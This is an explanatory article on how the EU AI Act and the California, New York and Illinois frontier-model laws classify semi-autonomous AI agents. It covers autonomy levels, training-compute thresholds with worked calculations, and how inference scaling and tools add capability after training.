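# Classifying semi-autonomous AI agents under compute- and model-based regulatory thresholds

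## Models, systems and agents as objects of regulation

An AI agent is a system that uses a model to plan several steps towards a goal and carry them out with tools, with limited human involvement. It is semi-autonomous when it carries out some steps alone while a person approves, watches or can stop others. Companies sell such agents for office work, programming, customer service and shopping, and regulators have to work out which of their rules apply to them.

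Laws on advanced AI classify what they regulate in two main ways. Capability-based classification depends on what a model can do, which regulators either measure directly or estimate from the computation used to train it. Deployment-based classification depends on where people use a finished system and for what purpose. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses both, partly for historical reasons. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts that the Act began in April 2021 as a law modelled on product safety, with risk tiers that depend on intended use. Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models later in the negotiations, and agents came into wide use only after that. An agent contains a model and is also a finished product, so both parts of the Act are relevant to it.

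### How an agent works

An office agent might read a small firm's mail, book its meetings and pay its invoices. Its core is a large language model, a program that takes in text (and often images) and returns text. The model cannot open a mailbox or move money on its own. It does so through the scaffold, the software around the model that supplies tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which to act. A tool is a function that the scaffold runs when the model requests it, such as a mailbox search, a calendar entry or a bank transfer. In the simplest case, memory is a file of notes.

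Suppose a supplier mails an invoice for €1,840. A run might go like this:

1. The new message starts the run. The scaffold puts together its standing instructions, a list of the tools, notes from earlier runs and the message itself, and sends all of it to the model as one long text.
2. The model returns a request to read the attached PDF. The scaffold reads the file and adds the contents to the text.
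3. The model receives the longer text and returns another request, this time for the matching purchase order. The scaffold fetches it. This is the loop, and it can go round three times or three hundred.
4. The amounts match, and the model requests payment. The scaffold contains a rule that transfers above €500 need a person's consent, so it halts and shows the bookkeeper a button.
5. The bookkeeper presses the button. The scaffold orders the transfer, sends the supplier a confirmation that the model has drafted, and saves a note about the supplier for next time.
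6. The model returns a closing message with no tool request in it, and the run ends.

The model produced only text throughout. The scaffold stored the passwords and carried out the actions, and a line in its configuration set the approval point in step 4.

There is no agreed definition of an agent, but the published ones overlap a good deal. In *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), Nannini, Smith and colleagues list five features: planning, using external tools, carrying out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changing the outside world, and adjusting the plan based on results. They regard tool use as the critical difference between an agent and a bare language model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, requires only tool use in its study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), defining an agent as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions.

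The model inside an agent often comes from another company. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all of them relied on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. Nine let the customer choose among model suppliers, so the same agent could switch from one company's model to a competitor's.

### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled work under the sea, and the levels of driving automation are a well-known descendant. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed five levels, which the TrustX framework and the Agent Index both use. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without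 its user, and they name each level after the role that remains for the user. Here is the scale with the office agent's invoices as the example:

| Level | User's role | What happens to the invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The bookkeeper decides what to do and in what order. The agent finds a purchase order or drafts a reply on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan for the week's invoices, the bookkeeper edits it, and they divide the work. The bookkeeper can take over any part. |
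| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks for preferences such as which supplier to pay first. The bookkeeper can comment or pause the run, but may have no way to take over. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops only when it needs a password, hits a failure or reaches a payment that requires consent. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent pays everything. The bookkeeper can read the log and press an emergency off-switch. |

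Levels 2 to 4 are semi-autonomous in the ordinary sense. Level 5 is a borderline case, because the only control left is to shut the agent down entirely.

Autonomy on this scale is separate from what an agent can access. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day unsupervised but can only use a calculator, so it has high autonomy and very little access. Conversely, an office agent with full access to the bank account has low autonomy if it asks before every transfer.

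An autonomy level means little without the name of its scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes one in which "consultant" is level 2 and describes the AI, while on the scale by Feng and colleagues it is level 3 and describes the human. The compendium also repeats a statement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, whereas Staufer and colleagues rate several products already on the market at level 5. Much of this disagreement arises because the scales define full autonomy differently. One scale in the compendium reserves the term for a system that can perform all tasks without oversight, while level 5 on the Feng scale requires only that the user cannot step in during the run. Nannini and colleagues tie "full autonomy" to a different table, in the international terminology standard ISO/IEC 22989, and distinguish it from a system changing its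 own goals.

An agent's level of autonomy depends on its settings as well as its model. Feng and colleagues show this by describing how an agent with the same model, tools, computer and request would behave at each of the five levels. Staufer and colleagues rated one real product, OpenAI's web-browsing assistant ChatGPT Agent, at levels 2 to 4. On business platforms, a customer typically configures an agent at level 1 or 2 with the platform's help, and the finished agent runs at levels 3 to 5, triggered by a new email or a changed database entry. HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval for actions by default, but those that start automatically can run in the background without it.

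Users can also change an agent's level of autonomy. Anthropic studied Claude Code, its programming agent, which at the time asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the setting. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for beginners, so they had replaced one kind of supervision with another. These figures come from one company's product, used overwhelmingly for software. 9to5Mac's *PSA* later reported that from 14 August 2026 Claude Code would by default start most subscribers in a mode where an automatic classifier checks each tool call for destructive or irreversible actions, replacing the repeated requests for approval. This change to a permission setting moves the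 agent towards level 4 on the Feng scale.

Testing an agent's level of autonomy is harder than describing it. Feng and colleagues suggest running the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adding approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. But an agent can fail the first round either because its model is too weak or because its scaffold pauses for an approval that nobody gives.

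### One agent, two legal objects

The AI Act has categories for models and systems, but none for the office agent as a whole. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. The models behind today's agents easily meet this definition. The distinction between model and system comes from *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model is an essential component of an AI system but becomes a system only when someone adds further components, "for example a user interface". In an agent, the scaffold supplies those components.

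So an agent built on another company's model gives rise to two regulated objects, as Nannini and colleagues put it, with different rules for each and often a different company responsible. Three roles matter:

- The model provider develops the general-purpose model and places it on the market. For the office agent this might be OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.
- The system provider develops the agent, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The Act also calls this company a downstream provider, because it integrates a model into a system.
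- The deployer uses the agent under its own authority. This is the small firm with the invoices. A private person who lets the same agent handle household bills is not a deployer, because the definition leaves out personal, non-professional use.

One company can hold several roles. If a model provider builds the office agent itself and sells it, under Recital 97 it has the system duties as well as the model duties. A firm that assembles an agent for its own staff and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer. A narrow exception applies to a company that uses its own model only for internal work that is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect anyone's rights. The exception does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most capable general-purpose models.

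On agent-building platforms, the roles of platform and customer overlap. For example, HubSpot supplies templates and connectors, OpenAI supplies the model, and the customer fills in the instructions and permissions. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product of platform and customer, in which neither fully controls or can see into the other's part.

### The definition of an AI system, clause by clause

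Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system through seven elements, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explains each one separately. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The system must be "machine-based". The office agent is software on a server, and nothing more turns on this.

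An AI system must operate "with varying levels of autonomy". This requirement is very easy to meet and does not separate agents from simpler software. The European Commission excludes only systems designed to work solely under full manual control. Software that produces an output from a person's typed input is independent enough, as long as nobody specified that output exactly. The office agent therefore meets the requirement at level 1 as well as at level 5. The degree of autonomy becomes relevant later, as a factor for the provider to consider when designing human oversight.

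Under the definition, a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and the word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a system can meet the definition without it. Nannini and colleagues count accumulated memory as adaptiveness. The Commission refers to self-learning capabilities, which may not include a growing file of notes about suppliers when the underlying model stays the same.

The system must pursue "explicit or implicit objectives". The guidelines define an explicit objective as one that the developer encodes, and an implicit objective as one that an observer can deduce from the system's behaviour. A user's instruction such as "pay whatever is due this week" does not exactly fit either definition, but the agent has enough objectives of both kinds to meet the requirement. The European Commission also distinguishes objectives from intended purpose, which is important for the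 rest of the Act. Objectives are internal to the system, such as matching each invoice to an order and keeping errors low. The intended purpose is the use for which the provider presents the system in its instructions, marketing and technical documents, which here might be "assistant for the accounts department of a small business".

The system must also infer "how to generate outputs" from its input. This element excludes software that follows only rules written by people, such as a mail filter that forwards every message with "invoice" in the subject line. The office agent is an AI system because its model learned from data. The €500 payment rule in its scaffold would fall outside the definition on its own, but it is part of a system that also infers.

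The outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The office agent can produce all four, since it estimates whether an invoice is a duplicate, drafts mail, proposes payments and makes them. The Commission considers a recommendation that takes effect automatically to be a decision, so a €90 payment below the agent's limit is a decision. A €1,840 payment that waits for the bookkeeper is a recommendation, but it would become a decision if the limit were raised to €2,000.

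Finally, the outputs must be able to "influence physical or virtual environments". A bank transfer meets this condition, but so does the output of an ordinary chatbot, because the Act lists content and recommendations among the outputs that can influence an environment. The clause therefore does not separate agents from models that only produce text, although Nannini and colleagues argue that it captures exactly this difference.

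The office agent is therefore an AI system. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment that postponed the Act's high-risk rules, did not change the definition, as the consolidated text in *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* confirms. The European Commission's service desk for the Act reaches the same conclusion about agents in general. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that agents are not a separate category and that the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are enough to cover them. The service desk says an agent will "typically" contain such a model and count as a system, but declines to be more precise because people use the word "agent" for different kinds of thing. It describes the Commission's views on agents as "only preliminary". The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* similarly maps the common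 features of agent definitions onto the OECD's existing definition of an AI system.

Being classified as an AI system imposes few duties on a provider by itself, and heavier duties depend on further triggers. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents are AI systems but not necessarily high-risk ones.

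### The triggers that laws use

These rules rely mainly on four triggers. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to make a model. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and US state laws on frontier models set theirs at 10^26. Capability is what the model can do, and the European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk on this basis, considering factors such as autonomy and tool use. Both triggers apply to the model inside the office agent, regardless of who built the rest of the agent.

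Criteria based on intended use apply to the agent as its provider presents it. The AI Act lists areas, such as education and the administration of justice, in which a system can count as high-risk, and separately covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Criteria based on developer size, usually measured by annual revenue, apply to the company. Some US state laws combine developer size with training compute and impose their fullest duties only on large firms that train the biggest models.

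## How training compute thresholds are set and counted

Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much computation a new model will take, because it has to reserve and pay for the chips. At that point nobody knows what the model will be able to do. Lawmakers wanted duties to apply to the most capable models before release, and training compute was a relevant measure available that early.

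Training compute also tracked capability fairly well. Larger models trained on more text predicted text better, at a predictable rate, and models that predicted text better generally did better at programming, mathematics and most other things people tested. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps data on AI models, describes training compute as a useful proxy for capabilities. The proxy worked best when the EU drafted its AI Act. Pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it, then accounted for 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*.

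*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued that training compute was the most suitable metric available for identifying models that deserve a regulator's attention. Training compute correlates with capability and risk, developers can quantify it early, and outsiders can in principle verify it. California's legislature used similar criteria when it told the state's Department of Technology to review the legal definition of a frontier model every year. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the definition will cover them, how simple the determination is, and whether other parties can check it.

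### The lines in Europe and in three US states

Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A model with such capabilities is a model with systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that the model will meet it. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025) reports that the notification includes the estimated compute and how it was calculated. The provider can attach arguments that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission accepts or rejects them. The Commission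 can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. Article 51(3) allows the Commission to amend the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, for reasons such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware.

Three US states set a threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". New York and Illinois copied this definition almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois text cited here is SB 315 before final passage, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate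 frontier AI* describes the same threshold in the enacted version. New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

In all three states the threshold is part of a definition, whereas in the EU it creates a presumption. The state definitions contain no procedure for a developer to argue that a model above 10^26 is harmless, or for an agency to add a model below that threshold.

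Compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts under all three state definitions and in the EU. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to high scores. The state definitions list both, along with the original training run and any "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". In the EU, Recital 111 includes all activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, and gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. Reinforcement learning is not among the examples, but it plainly fits the description.

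The EU and state texts treat synthetic data differently. Developers often use one model to write training material for another, which is called distillation when a large model's outputs train a smaller one. Under Recital 111, the operations spent generating that material count towards the new model's total. The state definitions do not mention these operations, and it would be a stretch to call a separate model's work a "modification" of the new model. A small model distilled from a very large one could therefore stay well below California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

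| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Same as California | Same as California |
| Effect of crossing it | Presumption, which the provider can contest | Model meets the definition | Model meets the definition | Model meets the definition |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count | Count | Count |
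| Generating synthetic data | Counts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Who revisits the line | Commission, by delegated act | Department of Technology recommends changes yearly, starting by 1 January 2027 | State office may recommend changes in yearly reports from 2028 | State agency may recommend changes in yearly reports from 2029 |

### Working out the number

As a rule of thumb, engineers estimate the compute of a pre-training run by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of training tokens (words or fragments of words), then by six. Six is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. It uses about two, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

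Suppose that the office agent runs on a model with 200 billion active parameters, and that the model trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly twice the EU threshold and less than a fifth of the American one. The same model is therefore presumed to be a model with systemic risk under EU law but is not a frontier model under California law. With the same number of parameters, it would have crossed the EU threshold after about 8 trillion training tokens and would need about 83 trillion to cross the American one.

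The formula counts only active parameters because many current models contain groups of parameters, called experts, and use only a few of these groups for each token. If the example model had a trillion parameters in total, using that number in the formula would give 9 × 10^25, which is five times the correct figure and just below the American threshold.

In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on general-purpose models with an annex on estimating compute. The annex covers this architecture-based approach and a hardware-based one, in which the provider multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that peak they reached. Ten thousand chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 52 days, also come to 1.8 × 10^25. Chips work faster at lower numerical precision, often about twice as fast,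 so assuming the wrong precision can alone put an outsider's estimate off by a factor of two. None of the laws gives a low-precision operation less weight than a high-precision one.

The rule of thumb fits reinforcement learning less well because the model has to generate its attempts, at about two operations per parameter and token, before training on them at about six. Eight is therefore a better multiplier if the developer trains on everything the model generates. The difference can change a model's classification only if the model is near a threshold. For example, pre-training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU line of 10^25. Reinforcement learning on 1.5 trillion tokens of the model's own attempts uses about 1.2 × 10^24 more, which brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25. Such cases should become more common as developers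 shift more effort to reinforcement learning.

A provider is supposed to estimate a model's training compute early. The Commission treats the lifecycle of a general-purpose model as beginning with the large pre-training run, and the two-week notification period can start as soon as a provider learns that a model *will* cross the threshold. A provider that has planned a run above 10^25 FLOP therefore cannot wait for it to finish before notifying. Under the state laws, too, a company can become a frontier developer by starting a run above the threshold those laws set.

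The guidelines also use compute to decide which models count as general-purpose. The Commission's working paper proposed 10^22 FLOP as an indication, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The final guidelines raised this to 10^23 and added that the model must be able to generate language, or images or video from text. The Act's recitals had used a billion parameters as a sign of generality. The Commission preferred compute because it combines model size and the amount of data in one figure, which the Commission describes as "straightforward for providers to estimate".

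### When a modifier becomes a model provider

Writing an agent's instructions, connecting its tools and setting its permissions involve no training. But an agent builder may also fine-tune a model it gets from another company, for example on correctly processed invoices. This could make the builder the provider of a new general-purpose model, with the duties that go with that role.

Under the Commission's guidelines, whether a company that modifies a model becomes a provider depends on how much compute the modification takes. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a modifier becomes a provider when it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assesses significance case by case, but generally presumes it when the modification uses more than one third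 of the original model's training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* instead treats the one-third threshold as the specific condition for becoming a provider. It adds that most fine-tuning falls below the threshold and that a modifier above it mainly has to document the modification. The difference in wording could matter to a company that used little compute to remove a model's safety training, because the Commission could still call that a significant change under the first description but not under the second.

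For the office agent the arithmetic is not close. Fine-tuning the example model on 10 billion tokens, which is a lot of invoices, costs

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP

or 0.07% of the original 1.8 × 10^25. A hundred of the chips described above would finish in three and a half days. One third of the original is 6 × 10^24, five hundred times as much, and would occupy ten thousand chips for more than two weeks. An agent builder with that kind of budget would probably be training its own models already.

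Developers tend to keep the original compute figure secret, so the builder may not know it. Under the guidelines, the builder then compares its own compute with one third of 10^25 if the original is a model with systemic risk, or one third of 10^23 if it is another general-purpose model. The invoice fine-tuning is below both thresholds, but only by a factor of about three for the second. A builder that trained the same model on 30 billion tokens, without knowing its original compute and with no sign that it had systemic risk, would cross the second threshold while using a tiny fraction of the original developer's compute.

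The one-third presumption depends on a ratio, so the larger the original model, the more compute a company can use to modify it without becoming responsible for the result as a model provider. A company that trains a small language model from scratch meets the Commission's indication of a general-purpose model at 10^23 FLOP. Oddly, a company that modifies the example model can use nearly sixty times that much before the presumption applies.

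California and New York law reach a similar outcome through their definition of a frontier developer, which covers a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the definition of such a model. A company that adds a little fine-tuning to someone else's 10^26 model has not used that much computing power itself, so on the natural reading it is outside the law. This is slightly uncertain because the counting rule includes both the original run and later modifications but does not address what happens when different companies carry them out. The position is clear for companies that train nothing. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) states that companies that only use, deploy, license, host or build applications on other developers' models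 are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act.

Compute thresholds apply to the company that trained a model only if the training used enough compute, and they almost never apply to a company that turns the model into an agent.

### Who crosses the lines now

Until recently, the common assumption was that frontier models would soon all be far above both the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds. Willison (2025) reported in March that, according to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not count as a 10^26 model and cost tens of millions of dollars to train, but later models would be far larger. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful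 of models were above 10^26 in the summer of 2026, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably less. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed this in a December 2026 article (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), and backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes the passage. The same post reports a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so the totals are not low because later stages of training were left out.

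"Most" leaves room for exceptions, which may be the models that matter most. The commenter Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above 10^26, and probably Claude Opus 5.5 too. Nesov's figures are guesses. Nesov had put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations, and after the disclosure considered the implications if the true figure were about a quarter of that. A close observer of the industry had misjudged which side of a legal threshold a whole family of models fell on.

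Duties under California's SB 53 depend on the model as well as the developer. Suppose Anthropic is a large frontier developer because it trained one of its models with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a safety framework that covers its frontier models and a transparency report for each new one. Neither requirement would apply to a new Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, however capable it is. If that model caused a serious incident, Anthropic would be "encouraged, but not required" to report it. An office agent built on the model would therefore run on a model that Anthropic regards as frontier but that falls outside the law's definition.

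According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned on the day of the disclosure that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. He gave as an example an incident connected with Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, that had fallen outside the rules for this reason. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. If lowering the threshold would cover more of Anthropic's models, at least some of them must have used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOPs of training compute, a range where the EU presumption already applies.

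### How fast a fixed line goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the results of many tests into a single capability scale to compare models that had never been evaluated on the same test. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves roughly sixfold a year.

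At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years, well below the EU threshold. The compute required falls tenfold in a little over 15 months, so lowering a threshold from the American 10^26 to the European 10^25 offsets about 15 months of progress.

This calculation is unreliable over long periods. EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, and three years at sixfold a year make a factor of 216. At that rate, matching a 10^25 FLOP model of that time would now take less than 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model of any kind. Some models that small may match it, but part of a small model's score often comes from distillation from a bigger one, whose compute does not appear in the small model's total, and new training methods do not necessarily help equally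 at every scale. The sixfold rate is best used to judge how often a threshold needs review. By this measure, California's yearly cycle looks about right, although the Department of Technology can only recommend changes and the legislature has to pass them.

A fixed compute threshold is missing more capable models as they take less compute to train. It is also covering more models that are no longer near the frontier, because growing budgets let more developers train above it. Epoch AI concluded from its projections that regulators who rely on a compute threshold will have to either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Anthropic's disclosure is a reason to lower it instead.

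Kumar and Manning also examined a moving threshold, set at one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. In their median forecast, it would capture a fairly stable 14 to 16 models a year, which solves the problem of the number growing each year. But it would not solve the problem of efficiently trained models falling below the threshold. If a competitor trained a model with 2 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would move to 2 × 10^26, and most of the 2026 Claude models would be even further below it than they are now. Developers also could not know before training where the threshold would be on the day of release, and early certainty was one of the main reasons for using compute.

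### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler propose training compute as an initial filter, not as the final measure of how dangerous a model is. A model above the threshold comes to the regulator's attention, for example through a notification, and evaluations and risk assessments then determine what the developer has to do. They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and recommend that regulators update thresholds and combine them with other metrics. Alternative filters also have serious problems. A capability test, for example, requires a finished or nearly finished model, and its result depends on who runs it and how hard they try.

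A first filter should err toward including too many models, because a later step will release the harmless ones, but nobody will look again at the dangerous ones it missed. The EU's arrangement is reasonable by this standard. Its threshold is low, providers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can include models below the threshold when it has other evidence. The main drawback is the number of models to process, but a few hundred by 2028 seems manageable, though not trivial, for an authority that covers the whole Union.

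The American threshold does worse. Most of one leading company's new models in 2026 fell below it, including some at the frontier, and the state definitions provide no other way to cover such models. California's legislature anticipated part of this problem, acknowledging in its SB 53 findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that more legislation may then be needed. The findings do not address a frontier model from a large company that was trained with too little compute to reach the threshold.

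One argument for the 10^26 threshold is that the most dangerous capabilities will appear first in the largest models. Nesov makes a version of this argument. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and the newest methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three, a developer would still need 10^26 operations to match it, and more to match its successors. The threshold would then cover each new level of capability when it first appears, which is when regulators know least about it. But both the training figure and the factor of three are guesses, and if the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a second developer could reproduce any particular level of capability below the threshold within months.

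The claim that outsiders can verify training compute also looks weaker than it did. Inspectors with access to a developer's records could check the number of chips and the hours they ran. The public has had to rely on estimates, and Kaplan reports that public estimates of Claude's training compute were typically too high. The EU obtains a compute figure and a method from each provider that notifies it. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to publish training compute, so a company that calculates its model's total at 9 × 10^25 operations doesn't have to disclose that figure, and a regulator has no routine way to check the calculation.

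Researchers have begun to look for a measure closer to capability than training compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Such limits would account for gains in efficiency, because a better training method lowers the loss whether or not it uses more chips. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. It therefore leaves out much of the training that makes an agent useful. Neither pretraining loss nor training compute accounts for the tools in an agent's scaffold or the compute it uses while it works.

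## Capability that agents gain after training

A model's training compute is fixed once training ends, but people can still increase what an agent can do with the model. They can let the agent work for longer, give it tools, improve its scaffold, run it many times, or have several copies share a job. None of this changes the model's parameters or counts toward the EU threshold or the three state thresholds.

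A second study titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, which Erben, Negele and colleagues wrote for the European Commission's research centre in 2025, recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to changes in a deployed model's parameters. The computation an agent uses while working for its user doesn't change those parameters, which is a reason to leave it out. Thresholds do count part of the computation used for distillation from a stronger model, because distillation happens during training.

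### Longer runs

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it reads or writes, so it can apply more computation to a hard problem only by processing more tokens. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an agent adds more text each time it calls a tool and reads the result. If an invoice matches no purchase order, the office agent with a small token budget stops and asks the bookkeeper. With a larger budget, it could search old mail, find that the supplier had merged two orders, and check the sum.

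Inference compute is the number of operations used to run a model. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites estimates that ten times more inference compute on a task can improve performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training compute. The gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the gains also depend on the task and on how the model searches for and checks answers.

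The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the company Irregular found that the levelling-off point has moved. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes how each ran some of its private hacking tests on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular up to 1,000 turns, both well above the usual limits. Because a model can read only so much text at once, AISI's scaffold condensed the history of the run as it grew.

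Recent models made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget, while older models gained less from the increase. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size required twice as many additional tokens as the one before. The runs were still cheap, at about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could move it across a risk threshold. The study covers only hacking, its samples are too small for precise success rates, and it does not establish exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold.

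AISI's July 2026 follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, expressed the effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on AISI's hacking tasks, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a week-long task billions. A low limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

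Outside hacking, the gains are uneven. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tests six models on five public tests with much larger inference budgets than testers normally allow. It also calculates the effect of splitting the budget for one long attempt across ten separate attempts.

| Test | Usual limit and larger limit, in tokens | Gain from the larger limit | Gain from ten attempts instead of one |
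|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 and 5 million | 11.9 points | 18.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million and 10 million | 11.7 points | 2.8 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million and 10 million | 1.3 points | 6.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million and 30 million | 0.3 points | 2.8 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 and 10 million | 0.3 points | 28.3 points |

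The FrontierMath figure rests on twelve problems and varies a lot between models. The gains on the two software tests are small partly because the usual limits were already generous, since AISI reports a rise of about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. HealthBench is the real exception, because a budget 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running its code. The office agent falls between these cases because it can check only some of its work. It can compare an invoice with an order, but it cannot tell whether the goods arrived unless somebody gives it access to the delivery records.

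### Many attempts

In the last column of the table, McFadyen and colleagues counted ten attempts as a success if any one of them was right, so in practice a person or a program has to recognise the right one. Programmers have automated tests for this, but a firm that lets an agent propose ten different payments has no such test and may find out which was correct only when a supplier complains.

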